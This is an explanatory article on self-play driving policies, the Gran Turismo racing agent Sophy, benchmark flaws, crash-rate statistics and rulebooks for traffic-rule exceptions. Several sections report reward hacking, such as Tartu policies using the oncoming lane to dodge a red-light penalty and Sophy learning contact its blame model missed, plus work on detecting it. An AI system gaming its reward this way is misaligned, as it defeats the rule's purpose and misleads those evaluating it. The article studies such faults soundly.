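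The developers also examined the collisions one by one. They counted 187 in Waymax's 44,097 scenes and judged that their policy had caused, and could have avoided, five of them. In most of the others, either two road users already overlapped when the scene began or a simulated car swerved into the policy's car. In nuPlan they counted 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes and attributed none to the policy. These are their own judgements, but the high scores do not depend on them, since the Waymax score counts all 187 collisions.

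The scenes in these tests began with cars where recorded drivers had been, but variants of the IDM controlled those cars from then on. Unlike a recording, this traffic reacts to the policy's car, but it does not hesitate, wave or misread intentions as people do. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the tests when it describes them as driving among human drivers.

On val14, TerraZero leads Gigaflow by only 0.39 points because its cars have fewer at-fault collisions and drive more smoothly, though Gigaflow's cars make slightly more progress. A replay of the human drivers' recorded driving in these scenes scores just 82.05, probably because a recording cannot respond when the simulated traffic behaves differently from the original. The replay's score is therefore not a measure of human skill, and exceeding it does not show that a system drives better than people.

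The best earlier system on InterPlan was SPDM, a rule-based planner that generates many candidate paths at each step and picks the one with the highest score. With 60 candidates, it scored 63.66 on InterPlan and 91.60 on val14. With 15, it did slightly better on val14, at 92.28, but fell to 42 on InterPlan. *TerraZero* presents this as a weakness of rule-based planners, which engineers have to tune for one kind of traffic at the expense of another. A single trained TerraZero network beat SPDM's best score on both benchmarks, although its developers also adjusted the network's reward and vehicle settings for each benchmark.

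Practice probably explains much of the lead, because the rare situations in InterPlan resemble the construction zones, crashes and jaywalkers that TerraZero's cars meet throughout training. On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenes, the policy rarely caused a crash but often failed to get far enough along the route. It scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions, 67.1 for progress and 71.31 overall.

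A policy can score well without driving like a person. Waymo runs a separate challenge that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. On the 2023 version, Gigaflow's policy scored 0.62 and TerraZero's scored 0.63, compared with 0.72 for the recorded drivers. A policy that keeps every car parked scores 0.50, so the useful part of the scale is narrow. Gigaflow's policy was least human-like in its choice of speed, where it scored 0.26, compared with 0.56 for the recorded drivers.

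The Gigaflow policy averaged its 3 million kilometres between incidents in a different kind of test, in which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put 50 copies on a map together, all with cautious settings. They removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' movements, switched to ordinary traffic lights and made every vehicle look 10 centimetres larger on each side than it was. They compare the result with 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers, and 24,800 kilometres per crash in a study of San Francisco. The two human figures differ by a factor of 33, largely because of where people drove and which crashes counted. Neither is directly comparable with the policy's figure, because the human drivers shared the road with other people, while the policy drove only among cautious copies of itself. The test shows that the copies drive very safely together, but it can't be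 used to predict how often the policy would crash among people.

### How much the engineers had specified

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward function minimalistic, though it has nine terms. The lane-keeping term alone has separate parts for driving in the lane's direction and staying near its centre. Another term rewards forward speed, which the researchers found helped cars avoid gridlock. "Minimalistic" better describes the simulated world, which had no scripted scenarios and no human drivers to imitate.

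*TerraZero*, named for its use of zero human demonstrations, specifies even more. Its reward function has twelve active terms for vehicles, covering arrival, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, two aspects of lane position, three aspects of speed and direction, a tiny reward for each step, stop signs and red lights. A car counts as having arrived only if it is within a set distance of its goal and moving at less than 3 metres per second, because otherwise it could collect the reward by racing past. It loses 5 points for failing to stop properly at a stop sign, as much as it earns from five arrivals, but only 4 for hitting another car at 10 metres per second, even with the highest collision weight.

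| Project | Behaviour the reward covered directly | Behaviour that emerged without its own term |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Arriving, avoiding collisions, staying on the road, smooth control, closing in on the goal | Keeping to lanes, obeying signals, first come first served at junctions, fast lanes |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | The above, plus lane position and direction, red lights, speed and reversing | Zipper merges, getting through roundabouts, turning back from blocked roads |
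| *TerraZero* | Much the same, plus stop signs | Getting past crashes and construction zones, driving on the left after training on the right |

Driving on the left is the most surprising item in the table. The developers trained one policy only on maps of American cities and then tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It scored 0.747 for realism there, almost the same as the 0.748 scored by a policy whose training maps included Singapore. *TerraZero* describes this as left-hand driving without explicit supervision.

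The policy had never seen a left-hand road, but its inputs include the direction of nearby lanes and its reward penalized driving against them, so the map determined which side it drove on. The policy still had to handle the other differences on a mirrored road, such as which turn crosses oncoming traffic. Gigaflow's engineers prepared for this more directly by including mirror images of their maps in training.

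### Lines the champions had not considered

Road benchmarks can show that a policy drives well, but they provide little evidence of whether it has found anything people could use. The clearest evidence that a policy can find such things comes from a video game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that Sony AI trained to race in the realistic PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport.

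Sophy learned by trial and error on 10 to 20 consoles with up to 20 cars each. Its basic reward was the distance it covered along the track, with penalties for leaving the course, touching a wall or letting the tyres slip. It could get round a track within a few hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95 per cent of the players in a large reference group. It then practised for at least nine more days to gain a few tenths of a second.

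In July 2021, three of the world's best players tried to beat Sophy's lap times. They could watch a "ghost" of its car as they drove.

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap (seconds) | Sophy's lap (seconds) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 | 1.547 |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 | 0.217 |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 | 1.808 |

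Sophy gained most of its time in the hardest corners. Racing drivers usually give up some speed on the way into a corner so that they can accelerate earlier on the way out. Fraga noticed that Sophy entered the corner faster than he did and still left it at least as fast. He said of this kind of line that "it was not a possibility before because we never realized it". Jones, by contrast, had been braking later than Sophy at the first corner of her track, but Sophy came out of the corner better and reached the next one first. She noticed this only after watching it drive. Takuma Miyazono, who raced against Sophy later, said in Michigan Public's *A.I. has mastered 'Gran Turismo'* that the program drove in a way he and his rivals would never have come up with, but that it made sense once he saw it.

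After Gallo had seen Sophy's line at Lago Maggiore, his best lap there fell from 114.466 to 114.181 seconds, slightly quicker than the lap that had beaten him. He was the only player in the reference data who had seen Sophy drive that track, and the only one whose time was within the range of 100 laps by Sophy. His improvement fits what the drivers said they had learned, but with one driver and no comparison group, ordinary practice could account for some of it.

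Not everything Sophy did was useful to people. In Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022), Jones said some of its lines were so tricky that she might manage them once but would never try them in a race. A person can learn to brake earlier after seeing Sophy do it, but may still be unable to drive a line that depends on exceptional precision.

Sophy also had advantages over the players. It knew the exact position of the track edges and the load on each tyre, and it reacted in about 25 milliseconds, while professional athletes typically need 200 to 250. To find out how much its reactions mattered, Wurman and colleagues retrained it at Lago Maggiore with delays of up to 250 milliseconds. It still beat the best human lap times, so fast reactions can't be the whole explanation. Sophy couldn't brake harder than a human player either, because the game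 applied the same physics to both.

### Teaching a racing car manners

Sophy was fastest alone on the track, but it lost to a human team by 86 points to 70 when it raced against other cars. In that match, held in the same month as the time trials, four copies of Sophy faced four leading Japanese players over three races, with the last worth double points. The researchers then enlarged the network, revised the training and rewards, and improved the mix of opponents Sophy practised against. Sophy's team won the rematch that October by 104 to 52.

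Racing etiquette was much of the difficulty. Cars may touch lightly, but race officials called stewards penalize contact they consider unfair. Their rules are ambiguous, and their decisions depend on context, such as what happened to each car afterward. The data Sophy received from the game showed only that two cars had touched, not whether a steward would penalize the contact.

The researchers first tried to work out who was to blame for each collision and penalize Sophy accordingly. As they refined this model of blame, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. This is probably because any such model fails to penalize some contact that a steward would, and a policy trained to maximize reward can learn to make that kind of contact. For the final races, the researchers instead penalized Sophy for every collision it was involved in, whoever caused it.

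That rule needed adjusting too. On the very fast Circuit de la Sarthe, raising the penalty made Sophy drive timidly, so the researchers instead added a further penalty for particular kinds of contact, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. Hitting a car from behind carried a separate penalty that grew with the square of the difference in speed, so a collision at a relative speed of 10 metres per second incurred 100 times the penalty of one at 1 metre per second.

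Training only against copies caused another problem. Sophy's copies brake at almost the same point before a corner, but a person may brake a fraction of a second earlier. A policy trained only against copies hasn't encountered this, so it runs into the human driver and receives the penalty. Unlike in chess or Go, where an opponent's weak move can only help the other player, a driver's weak move in racing can get the car behind penalized.

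The researchers therefore also trained Sophy against older versions of itself and the game's slower built-in drivers. Training only against the built-in drivers made Sophy too aggressive, while training against aggressive opponents made it less competitive.

Some skills also needed scripted practice. To overtake on a straight, a car often uses the slipstream, the region of reduced air resistance behind the car in front. If the car in front always keeps right during training, Sophy learns to pass only on the left, and a human driver ahead who keeps left can easily block it. The researchers avoided this by scripting opponents to drive along different paths.

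Even after all this, the developers did not rely on the reward to identify the best-behaved policy. Training produced many versions with slightly different strengths, and a committee chose among them using test results, videos and test drivers' opinions. At Sarthe, where the start was chaotic, the developers used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a more competitive one for the rest. Sophy's team still received two penalties for excessive contact in that race, and the human team received one.

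Sophy also remained weak at strategy. It overtook at the first opportunity, sometimes so early on a straight that its opponent had room to pass it again. It even tried to pass cars that were about to serve a penalty, when it could have waited for them to slow down. Discounting may have contributed, because with Sophy's settings a reward half a minute away counted for about 4 per cent of its full value.

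In 2022, after Sophy had beaten the champions, its developers were planning to adapt it to challenge ordinary players without being unbeatable. They were also investigating whether one policy could drive any car on any track. The version that beat the champions had needed a separate policy for each combination of car and track. By February 2023, according to Scientific American, players could race against Sophy in the latest version of Gran Turismo.

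### How much a racetrack resembles a street

Racing has more in common with everyday driving than most games do. Cars pass within centimetres of one another, physics limits what they can do, and drivers have to follow customs that are not fully written down. Sophy's difficulty with people who brake early could easily occur on a street, where a car trained among copies of itself might follow a human driver too closely.

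Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who works on automated vehicles and reviewed the research for the journal that published it, saw a lesson for road cars. Their designers usually use a neural network to interpret the surroundings but physics-based calculations to plan the car's movements. Sophy showed that a network could learn to plan the movements too. But Gerdes also told NPR that nobody could simply take the results and try them on an automated car the next day. Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was more doubtful, pointing to cyclists, pedestrians, animals, bad weather and objects falling off trucks, none of which appear in the game.

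Racing also differs from street driving in what people want and who judges them. Everyone on a racetrack has the same goal and has agreed to compete for it, while a parent with a pushchair and a delivery driver on a street want different things and have not agreed to a contest. Racing stewards review an incident at once and can penalize a driver during the race, but nobody reviews most near misses on a street. Stewards also tolerate some contact, while even a light bump between a car and a cyclist can cause serious injury.

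Racing also makes it unusually easy to tell whether an unfamiliar manoeuvre is an improvement. Jones could tell that Sophy's approach to the first corner worked because Sophy reached the next corner before her and had a faster lap overall. Street driving has no equivalent measure. If a car changes lanes two seconds before a turn, its journey time doesn't show whether the driver behind had enough warning.

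## How can a new strategy be told from an error?

To judge an unfamiliar manoeuvre, someone has to find out what produced it and decide whether it was acceptable. Sisask and colleagues did this in unusual detail for the driving policies they trained in Tartu, Estonia, and published the results in August 2026. They hope to put a learned driver on the city's streets, so they reviewed hundreds of recordings and built their own test scenes to see where the policies went wrong.

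### Learning to drive in Tartu

The researchers trained their policies by self-play on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of drivable lanes. The map includes small residential streets, roundabouts and junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes. Each training episode lasted 20 to 40 seconds and took place in a 200-metre-wide square of the map. The simulator placed 32 vehicles there, from bicycles to buses, along with up to 48 stationary vehicles and some pedestrians who walked along fixed paths. Traffic lights were off in half the episodes and changed at random times in the others.

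The reward function closely follows Gigaflow's, with a tiny bonus at each step for moving along the lane at 2.5 metres per second or more. It has no term for giving way to another driver, stopping at a stop sign or letting a pedestrian cross. If the cars learned to do these things, the incentive must have come from other terms, most likely the collision penalty.

The researchers trained two kinds of network. The simpler one, Deep Sets, condenses everything around the car into a short summary, while the Transformer can relate each observed object to every other. Both have about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's policy has. Over eight to ten days of training on one graphics processor each, Deep Sets gathered 630 years of driving experience and the slower Transformer gathered 57, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

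| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving score, average of three route sets | 25 | 23 | 94.7 |
| Share of CARLA route completed, same average | 48% | 77% | 98% |
| Waymax score | 93.61 | 96.35 | 99.16 |

These scores are far too low for a real road, but they don't show which behaviours were at fault. In Waymax, for example, the researchers looked at 56 failures. In 18 per cent, the car drove too close to the edge of the road and hit it, which is plainly an error. In another 20 per cent, the simulator had placed a vehicle directly in front of the car or inside it.

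### Red lights

The Transformer ran many red lights in CARLA. The researchers watched recordings of 110 of these violations and estimate that about 84 per cent came from a difference between the training rule and CARLA's. In training, a car lost points if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA records a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, even if it has already crossed the line. A car that crossed the line just before the light changed could therefore follow the training rule and still break CARLA's. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues similarly attributed 16 per cent of Gigaflow's infractions in CARLA to imprecise red-light and stop-sign checks.

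The remaining 16 per cent, or about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The Tartu simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The line doesn't extend into the oncoming lane, so the policy used that lane to drive round the line and ran the red light without a penalty. Gigaflow's policy hardly ever ran red lights, although its simulator handled them in much the same way as far as the Tartu researchers could tell. They can't explain the difference.

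### Stop signs and junctions

The researchers also watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent, no other vehicle was at the junction or the car did not need to interact with one. In 24 per cent, the car stopped to give way, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, about 16 cases, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. All 117 broke the traffic code, but only the behaviour in the last group needs to be fixed urgently.

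To study junctions more closely, the researchers built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if both kept their speed. No collisions occurred, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. The copies had learned a workable arrangement, but it often reverses the legal priority, and a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

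### Pedestrians and lane changes

At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39 per cent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in front of the crosswalk in 14 per cent of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and passed in front of the pedestrian in 15 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind a walking pedestrian as yielding, for a total of 85 per cent.

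Driving behind someone who is walking away can be efficient and harmless, but the simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths and never stopped or turned back. A person who steps back to pick up a dropped glove would be in the car's path.

The policy also made late lane changes like the one that alarmed the passenger. In 128 scenes, the car started in the wrong lane for a turn at a junction, and in all but one it turned from the correct lane. For left turns, it moved over only one to three seconds before the turn. For about 90 per cent of right turns, it began moving over almost immediately and did so more gradually.

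The reward function was the same for both sides, so a missing reward for moving over early may have left the timing unconstrained, but it can't explain why the policy was late on one side and early on the other. Sisask and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Odd driving that the settings asked for

Some of the strange driving in training was deliberate, a result of reward conditioning. To check whether this conditioning produced different driving styles, the researchers recorded what happened in the last tenth of the Transformer's training.

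Cars with a very low penalty for hitting the edge of the road hit it more often. Raising the penalty's weight above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, made no further difference. Pairs in which both cars had a collision weight below 0.1 were 1 per cent of all pairs but accounted for 8 per cent of collisions. In 49 per cent of collisions, one of the cars had a weight that low, though only about a fifth of pairs would include such a car. Cars also kept close to their preferred offset from the lane centre, except when it was nearly 30 centimetres to the right, where there may not have been enough room.

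An engineer needs to know a car's settings before judging its driving. The researchers set every penalty to its highest training value for the tests in CARLA and Tartu, so the cars that drove round red lights already had the strongest red-light penalty available. Raising it further would not have helped, because a car that goes round the stop line never incurs it.

The name of a setting can also be misleading. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compares aggressive, normal and cautious versions of one reward-conditioned policy. The cautious version exceeded the comfort limits far more often than the normal one, because its low speed limit and large preferred gap made it constantly adjust its speed.

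### Six questions about an odd manoeuvre

The Tartu review suggests several ways to tell a new strategy from an error, and other research adds more. The list below combines them, but no single study has proposed or applied all of it.

- Does the behaviour serve the purpose of the rule, or only the way engineers encoded it?
- Does it survive when they close the loophole?
- Does the car use the feature it seems to obey?
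- Does it work with road users who are not copies of the policy?
- Does it depend on false physics?
- Does it recur across training runs and maps?

The questions about purpose and about other road users help decide whether the behaviour is acceptable, while the rest are mainly about what caused it.

### Purpose, encoding and loopholes

Engineers can encode a rule too narrowly, as with the stop line that covered only one lane, or too broadly, as with the CARLA check that flagged cars already past the line. Benchmarks also penalize the same violation differently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan doesn't penalize it.

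Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, looked for such gaps in NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a car's plan for the next four seconds in recorded scenes. They built 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical on everything the score measures, but in one plan of each pair the car drove against traffic, for 8.8 metres on average. The average difference in score was about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the original formula gives driving direction a weight of zero.

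A measure can even reward something different from what its name suggests. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) finds that the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in CARLA, mostly measured how long a car stood still. The correlation between the score and time spent standing still was 0.97, and a corrected score based on distance reduced it to 0.06.

Once engineers find a loophole, they can close it and retrain the policy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking that exploits a flawed reward from reward hacking that exploits a poorly constrained environment, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. The red-light trick could fit either group, since engineers could fix it by changing the reward or by extending the line across the whole road. Sisask and colleagues propose changing the reward, with an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red, but they have not tested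 it.

If the retrained car waited at the light, the gap in the penalty was probably the reason it had used the oncoming lane. If it drove straight through despite the penalty, the weight on red lights would also be too low. It might also avoid the light by turning right, doubling back and turning right again. Some human drivers do this too, and whether it is acceptable depends on the street.

### Hiding the stop line

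Sisask and colleagues tested whether cars that waited behind stop lines were responding to the lines. They ran their 63 junction scenes again with the stop lines hidden from the policy, and which car gave way changed in only one scene. The lines therefore had almost no effect on which car yielded, which probably depended on the two cars' positions and speeds.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the Gigaflow policy in a similar way. They removed other road users from a scene one at a time and measured how much the probabilities of the policy's actions changed. A large change means the policy was responding to that road user. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) instead measured how strongly a network weights each input, and found that the weight on the planned route differed by a factor of two between two reward designs. This suggests that the reward affects which inputs a policy uses,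 but removing an input tests more directly whether the policy uses it.

In a removal test, *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a planner's live camera images with stored impressions from earlier drives at the same place. These could show the road layout, but not the current traffic or the colour of a traffic light. The planner still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 for the original with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored impressions.

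The planner with memories drove more cautiously, especially where traffic was usually dense. Löwens and colleagues examined scenes where it stopped for a red light or a crosswalk. In most of them, the car was already braking when the test began, so the planner only had to keep braking. Its scores fell much further on the simulators Bench2Drive and RealEngine, where the car's actions affect what happens next. A high NAVSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a planner reacts to traffic. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy without vision that ranked highest on a NAVSIM score because of a flaw in the scoring.

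### Driving among strangers

A convention learned among copies has to be tested with other kinds of road user. Cornelisse and colleagues run their tests among copies, among IDM vehicles and in human replay, where the other road users repeat recorded human movements. These settings complement each other. The replayed road users are the only ones that drive like people, but they cannot react as the copies and IDM vehicles can.

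In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a self-play policy caused a collision in 0.5 per cent of difficult scenes when the other vehicles were copies of itself. The rate was 4.0 per cent among IDM vehicles, 4.6 per cent among vehicles controlled by SMART, the imitation-trained model, and higher still in human replay. The policy also had 51 at-fault collisions in 1,000 scenes among cautious drivers, compared with 36 among aggressive ones. That difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to assume that cautious drivers are easier to handle.

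The Tartu policy also had trouble with unfamiliar vehicles. In CARLA, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both braked in time, but then neither made room and the car was stuck. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on cooperation from other vehicles.

Such cooperation can take odd forms. In one scene from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a cautious car waiting at a junction reversed to make room for an aggressive one turning across its path. This worked in the simulator, but a human driver waiting behind the cautious car would probably not have expected it to reverse.

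### Roads with too much grip

In the first Tartu experiments, cars took sharp bends at speeds that would be impossible on a real road. The researchers fixed this by limiting the grip of the tyres. On a flat bend of radius r, the highest speed a car can hold is

v = √(μgr)

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and μ, the coefficient of friction, describes the grip. The simulator now picks a value of μ between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, that gives a top speed between 42 and 57 kilometres an hour. A car that goes faster slides wide. The policy does not receive the value of μ, so it can't simply drive at the limit for each car.

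The researchers also varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where vehicles respond in a more complicated way.

Whether a behaviour looks good can depend on the software between the policy and the wheels. Most of the planners that Zhu and colleagues studied output a path, and a separate controller steers a simulated car along it, smoothing out any jerkiness in the path. In 288 difficult scenes, they compared this with direct playback, in which the simulator simply moves the car to the planned positions.

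Reinforcement learning raised the average score of a planner called Qwen-Drive by 0.136 when the simulator carried out its plans with the controller, but lowered it by 0.388 when the simulator used playback. Training reduced the number of times the car left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but increased it from 26 to 111 with playback. Two other planners also got worse under playback, while two kept their gains under both methods. For the three that got worse, the apparent improvement depended on how the simulator carried out their plans.

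To check for this kind of problem, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends comparing the action a policy requests with the one the simulator executes. If the behaviour looks physically impossible, it suggests trying to reproduce the result with a scripted policy. If a few lines of fixed instructions can also take a bend at 100 kilometres an hour, the fault is in the simulator.

### Habit or accident?

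A manoeuvre that happens once may be a chance result of the scene. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as a pattern of actions that recurs across episodes, varies in strength, and applies only in certain situations. The paper expresses a behaviour as a single number calculated from the policy.

For late lane changes, an engineer could collect 1,000 scenes in which the car is in the wrong lane eight seconds before a turn, and average the probability that the policy begins to move over. A low average would mean that the policy strongly tends to wait. The engineer could then compare policies on the same scenes, without waiting for a late lane change to cause a crash.

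Such comparisons should cover several training runs as well as several maps, because a habit can be completely stable within one run and absent from the next, as with Lerer and Peysakhovich's left-driving and right-driving groups. Sisask and colleagues tested lane changes only with the Transformer and only in Tartu, so the policy's late left turns could come from the reward, the shape of the city's junctions or chance events early in training.

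### Two behaviours compared

Going round a red light in Tartu and turning back from a blocked road in Gigaflow were both unscripted, and either can put a car where other drivers don't expect it. But the six questions clearly distinguish them.

| Question | Going round a red stop line | Turning back from a blocked road |
|---|---|---|
| Does it serve the rule's purpose? | No, the car enters the junction on red | Yes, the car avoids the obstruction and can still reach its destination |
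| Does it survive closing the loophole? | Untested, but probably not | No loophole known |
| Does the car use the relevant feature? | Probably, since it steers round the line | Yes, adding an obstruction changes its route |
| Does it work with strangers? | Only if the oncoming lane is clear | Yes, in tests with a scripted car |
| Does it depend on false physics? | No sign of it | Probably not, since the manoeuvre suits the size of the vehicle, but no real car has tried it |
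| Does it recur? | Yes on unfamiliar maps, but rarely if at all in Gigaflow | Gigaflow trained on eight maps, but separate runs are unreported |

The test with the scripted car is especially useful because it shows the Gigaflow policy adapting its manoeuvre to a driver that was not a copy of itself. The policy made a three-point turn when the oncoming car stopped, but drove round the block when the car kept going.

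Adding up the answers would be a mistake. The red-light manoeuvre works without unrealistic physics, recurs on new maps and probably depends on the stop line, but these answers show only that it is a habit the car really learned. It is still unacceptable because it defeats the purpose of the light. The answers about its cause help engineers choose how to fix it.

The late left-turn lane change is harder to classify. The car nearly always reaches the correct lane, which is the rule's most obvious purpose. The manoeuvre is also physically plausible. Shifting 3.5 metres sideways in two seconds requires a sideways acceleration of at least 3.5 metres per second squared. Even the slipperiest simulated road allows about 6.9, though the Tartu comfort penalty begins at 3. Whether the manoeuvre is safe depends on how a human driver in the next lane would react, which is unknown.

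### Looking for faults before they cause harm

Watching recordings is slow, so researchers are trying to automate some of it. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), Shihab, Akter and Sharma built detectors for six kinds of reward hacking and ran them on 15,247 training episodes. Their countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6 per cent in controlled experiments, but they found the trade-offs harder to manage in practice, partly because of false alarms. They worked with Atari games, simulated robots and custom environments, so their results may not carry over to traffic.

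A simpler method is to watch for training that raises the total score while a separate measure gets worse. Zhu and colleagues found this in a planner called ReCogDrive. Reinforcement learning raised the score of its smaller version from 0.863 to 0.905, while its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both, so the trade-off is not inevitable. In Tartu, counting the metres driven in the oncoming lane near traffic lights would probably have exposed the red-light trick early, but only if someone had thought to count them.

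Scenario-based testing puts the car in situations likely to reveal faults. CARLA's hazards, for example, follow a classification of what happens before real crashes. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* selects 1,000 recorded scenes with features such as crossing paths, close calls and many nearby road users. When the other vehicles were controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), its self-play policy caused collisions in 4.0 per cent of these scenes, compared with 1.4 per cent of randomly chosen ones.

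Learned policies do not always do best in such tests. *LaWanle* (2026) cites an evaluation with 28 kinds of safety-critical event, in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for a rule-based planner. Unfamiliar driving by a learned policy should therefore not be presumed to be better.

Scenario tests find faults quickly, but they don't give a crash rate for ordinary driving. That would require knowing how often each situation occurs on the road and how people would respond to the car. The tests also tend to cover hazards that someone has thought of or recorded. The researchers saw a car use the oncoming lane to get round a red light, which nobody had designed a scene to test.

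### How far is far enough?

The absence of crashes in a test is reassuring only if the test was long enough. Suppose a car has the same small probability p of crashing in every kilometre, independently of the others. Its chance of driving n kilometres without a crash is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A car that crashes on average 3 times every n kilometres has about a 5 per cent chance of driving n kilometres without a crash. So if a car has driven n kilometres without a crash, its true crash rate is below 3/n per kilometre with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

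The rule applies to scenes as well as kilometres. Sisask and colleagues saw no collisions in 63 junction scenes, so the collision rate in such scenes is probably below 3/63, or one in 21. That upper limit is still far higher than the rate at which human drivers crash at junctions.

The distances become large when crashes are rare. The table uses the two human crash rates that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite and an invented rate for a much rarer harm. The last column is for a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day.

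| Rate to rule out | Distance needed without an incident | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One crash per 24,800 km (San Francisco study) | 74,400 km | 2.5 days |
| One police-reported crash per 829,000 km (United States) | 2.5 million km | 83 days |
| One severe harm per 100 million km (invented) | 300 million km | 27 years |

A single crash in the record raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the fleet would need 3.9 million kilometres to rule out the American rate. Changing the driving policy also weakens the evidence, because the fleet drove the earlier kilometres under the old policy.

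At Gigaflow's training cost per kilometre, simulating the 300 million kilometres would come to less than 1,500 dollars. But this would only put an upper limit on the crash rate in the simulator, not on roads shared with people.

The same problem applies to a single habit. Suppose that one in 50,000 late lane changes ends in a collision. Ruling out a rate that high would take 150,000 late lane changes without a collision, and a car that made ten a day would need 41 years. A simulator could run them far faster, but the result would depend on whether the simulated drivers brake, swerve or fail to notice as often as real ones do.

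## When is it acceptable for an automated driver to depart from a rule?

Traffic law allows exceptions to many of its rules, but only some are easy to turn into software. The easiest are those with written conditions. Britain's Highway Code forbids drivers to cross a solid white centre line, but if the road is clear they may cross it when necessary to pass a stationary vehicle or overtake a cyclist moving at 10 miles an hour or less. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for American state laws, lets a driver use the wrong side of the road to get round an obstruction if the driver gives way to oncoming traffic.

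Police officers can also override the usual rules. In Germany, their signals take precedence over signs and traffic lights, but a driver they wave through a red light must still take care not to hit anyone. A car's software would have to recognise the officer and interpret the gesture.

Some rules are vague on purpose. California forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" for the weather, visibility, traffic and road surface. A court can decide afterwards whether a driver's speed was reasonable in fog, but an engineer has to choose the speed in advance.

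English courts excuse a driver who broke the law as a last resort to escape a threat of death or serious injury, if the response was reasonable and proportionate. In *Buckoke v Greater London Council* (1971), the judge Lord Denning imagined a fire-engine driver at a red light who sees a clear road ahead and a man trapped in a burning house. Denning accepted that driving through would be an offence, but said that nobody should prosecute the driver, who deserved congratulations. The law has since exempted emergency vehicles. A car manufacturer can't rely on such leniency, because it has to decide beforehand what all its cars will do.

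### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to write such decisions down, developed for nuTonomy's cars. Each rule scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed-limit rule might multiply the time spent above the limit by the size of the excess. A rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes. No rule forbids any outcome completely, because sometimes every option is bad and the car still has to choose.

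A rulebook ranks these rules by importance. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, there is a more important rule that A violates less. If the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares plans on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts to consider a car that comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A solid double centre line forbids crossing, but the oncoming lane is empty.

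Suppose the car is driving at 40 kilometres an hour and the cyclist at 20, and the solid line ends after 400 metres. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, the cyclist takes up the outermost metre, and the car is 1.9 metres wide. The car could wait behind the cyclist, pass within the lane and leave a gap of 0.6 metres, or cross the line by 0.9 metres and leave a gap of 1.5 metres.

| Rule, most important first | Wait | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
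|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hit anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the cyclist 1.5 metres | 0 | 0.9 metres short | 0 |
| Stay on this side of the solid line | 0 | 0 | 4.8 seconds over it |
| Avoid delay | 36 seconds | 0 | 0 |

All three plans tie on the first rule. The second rule eliminates squeezing past the cyclist and the third eliminates crossing the line, so the car waits. The result is the same under the Highway Code, because the cyclist is riding at more than 10 miles an hour.

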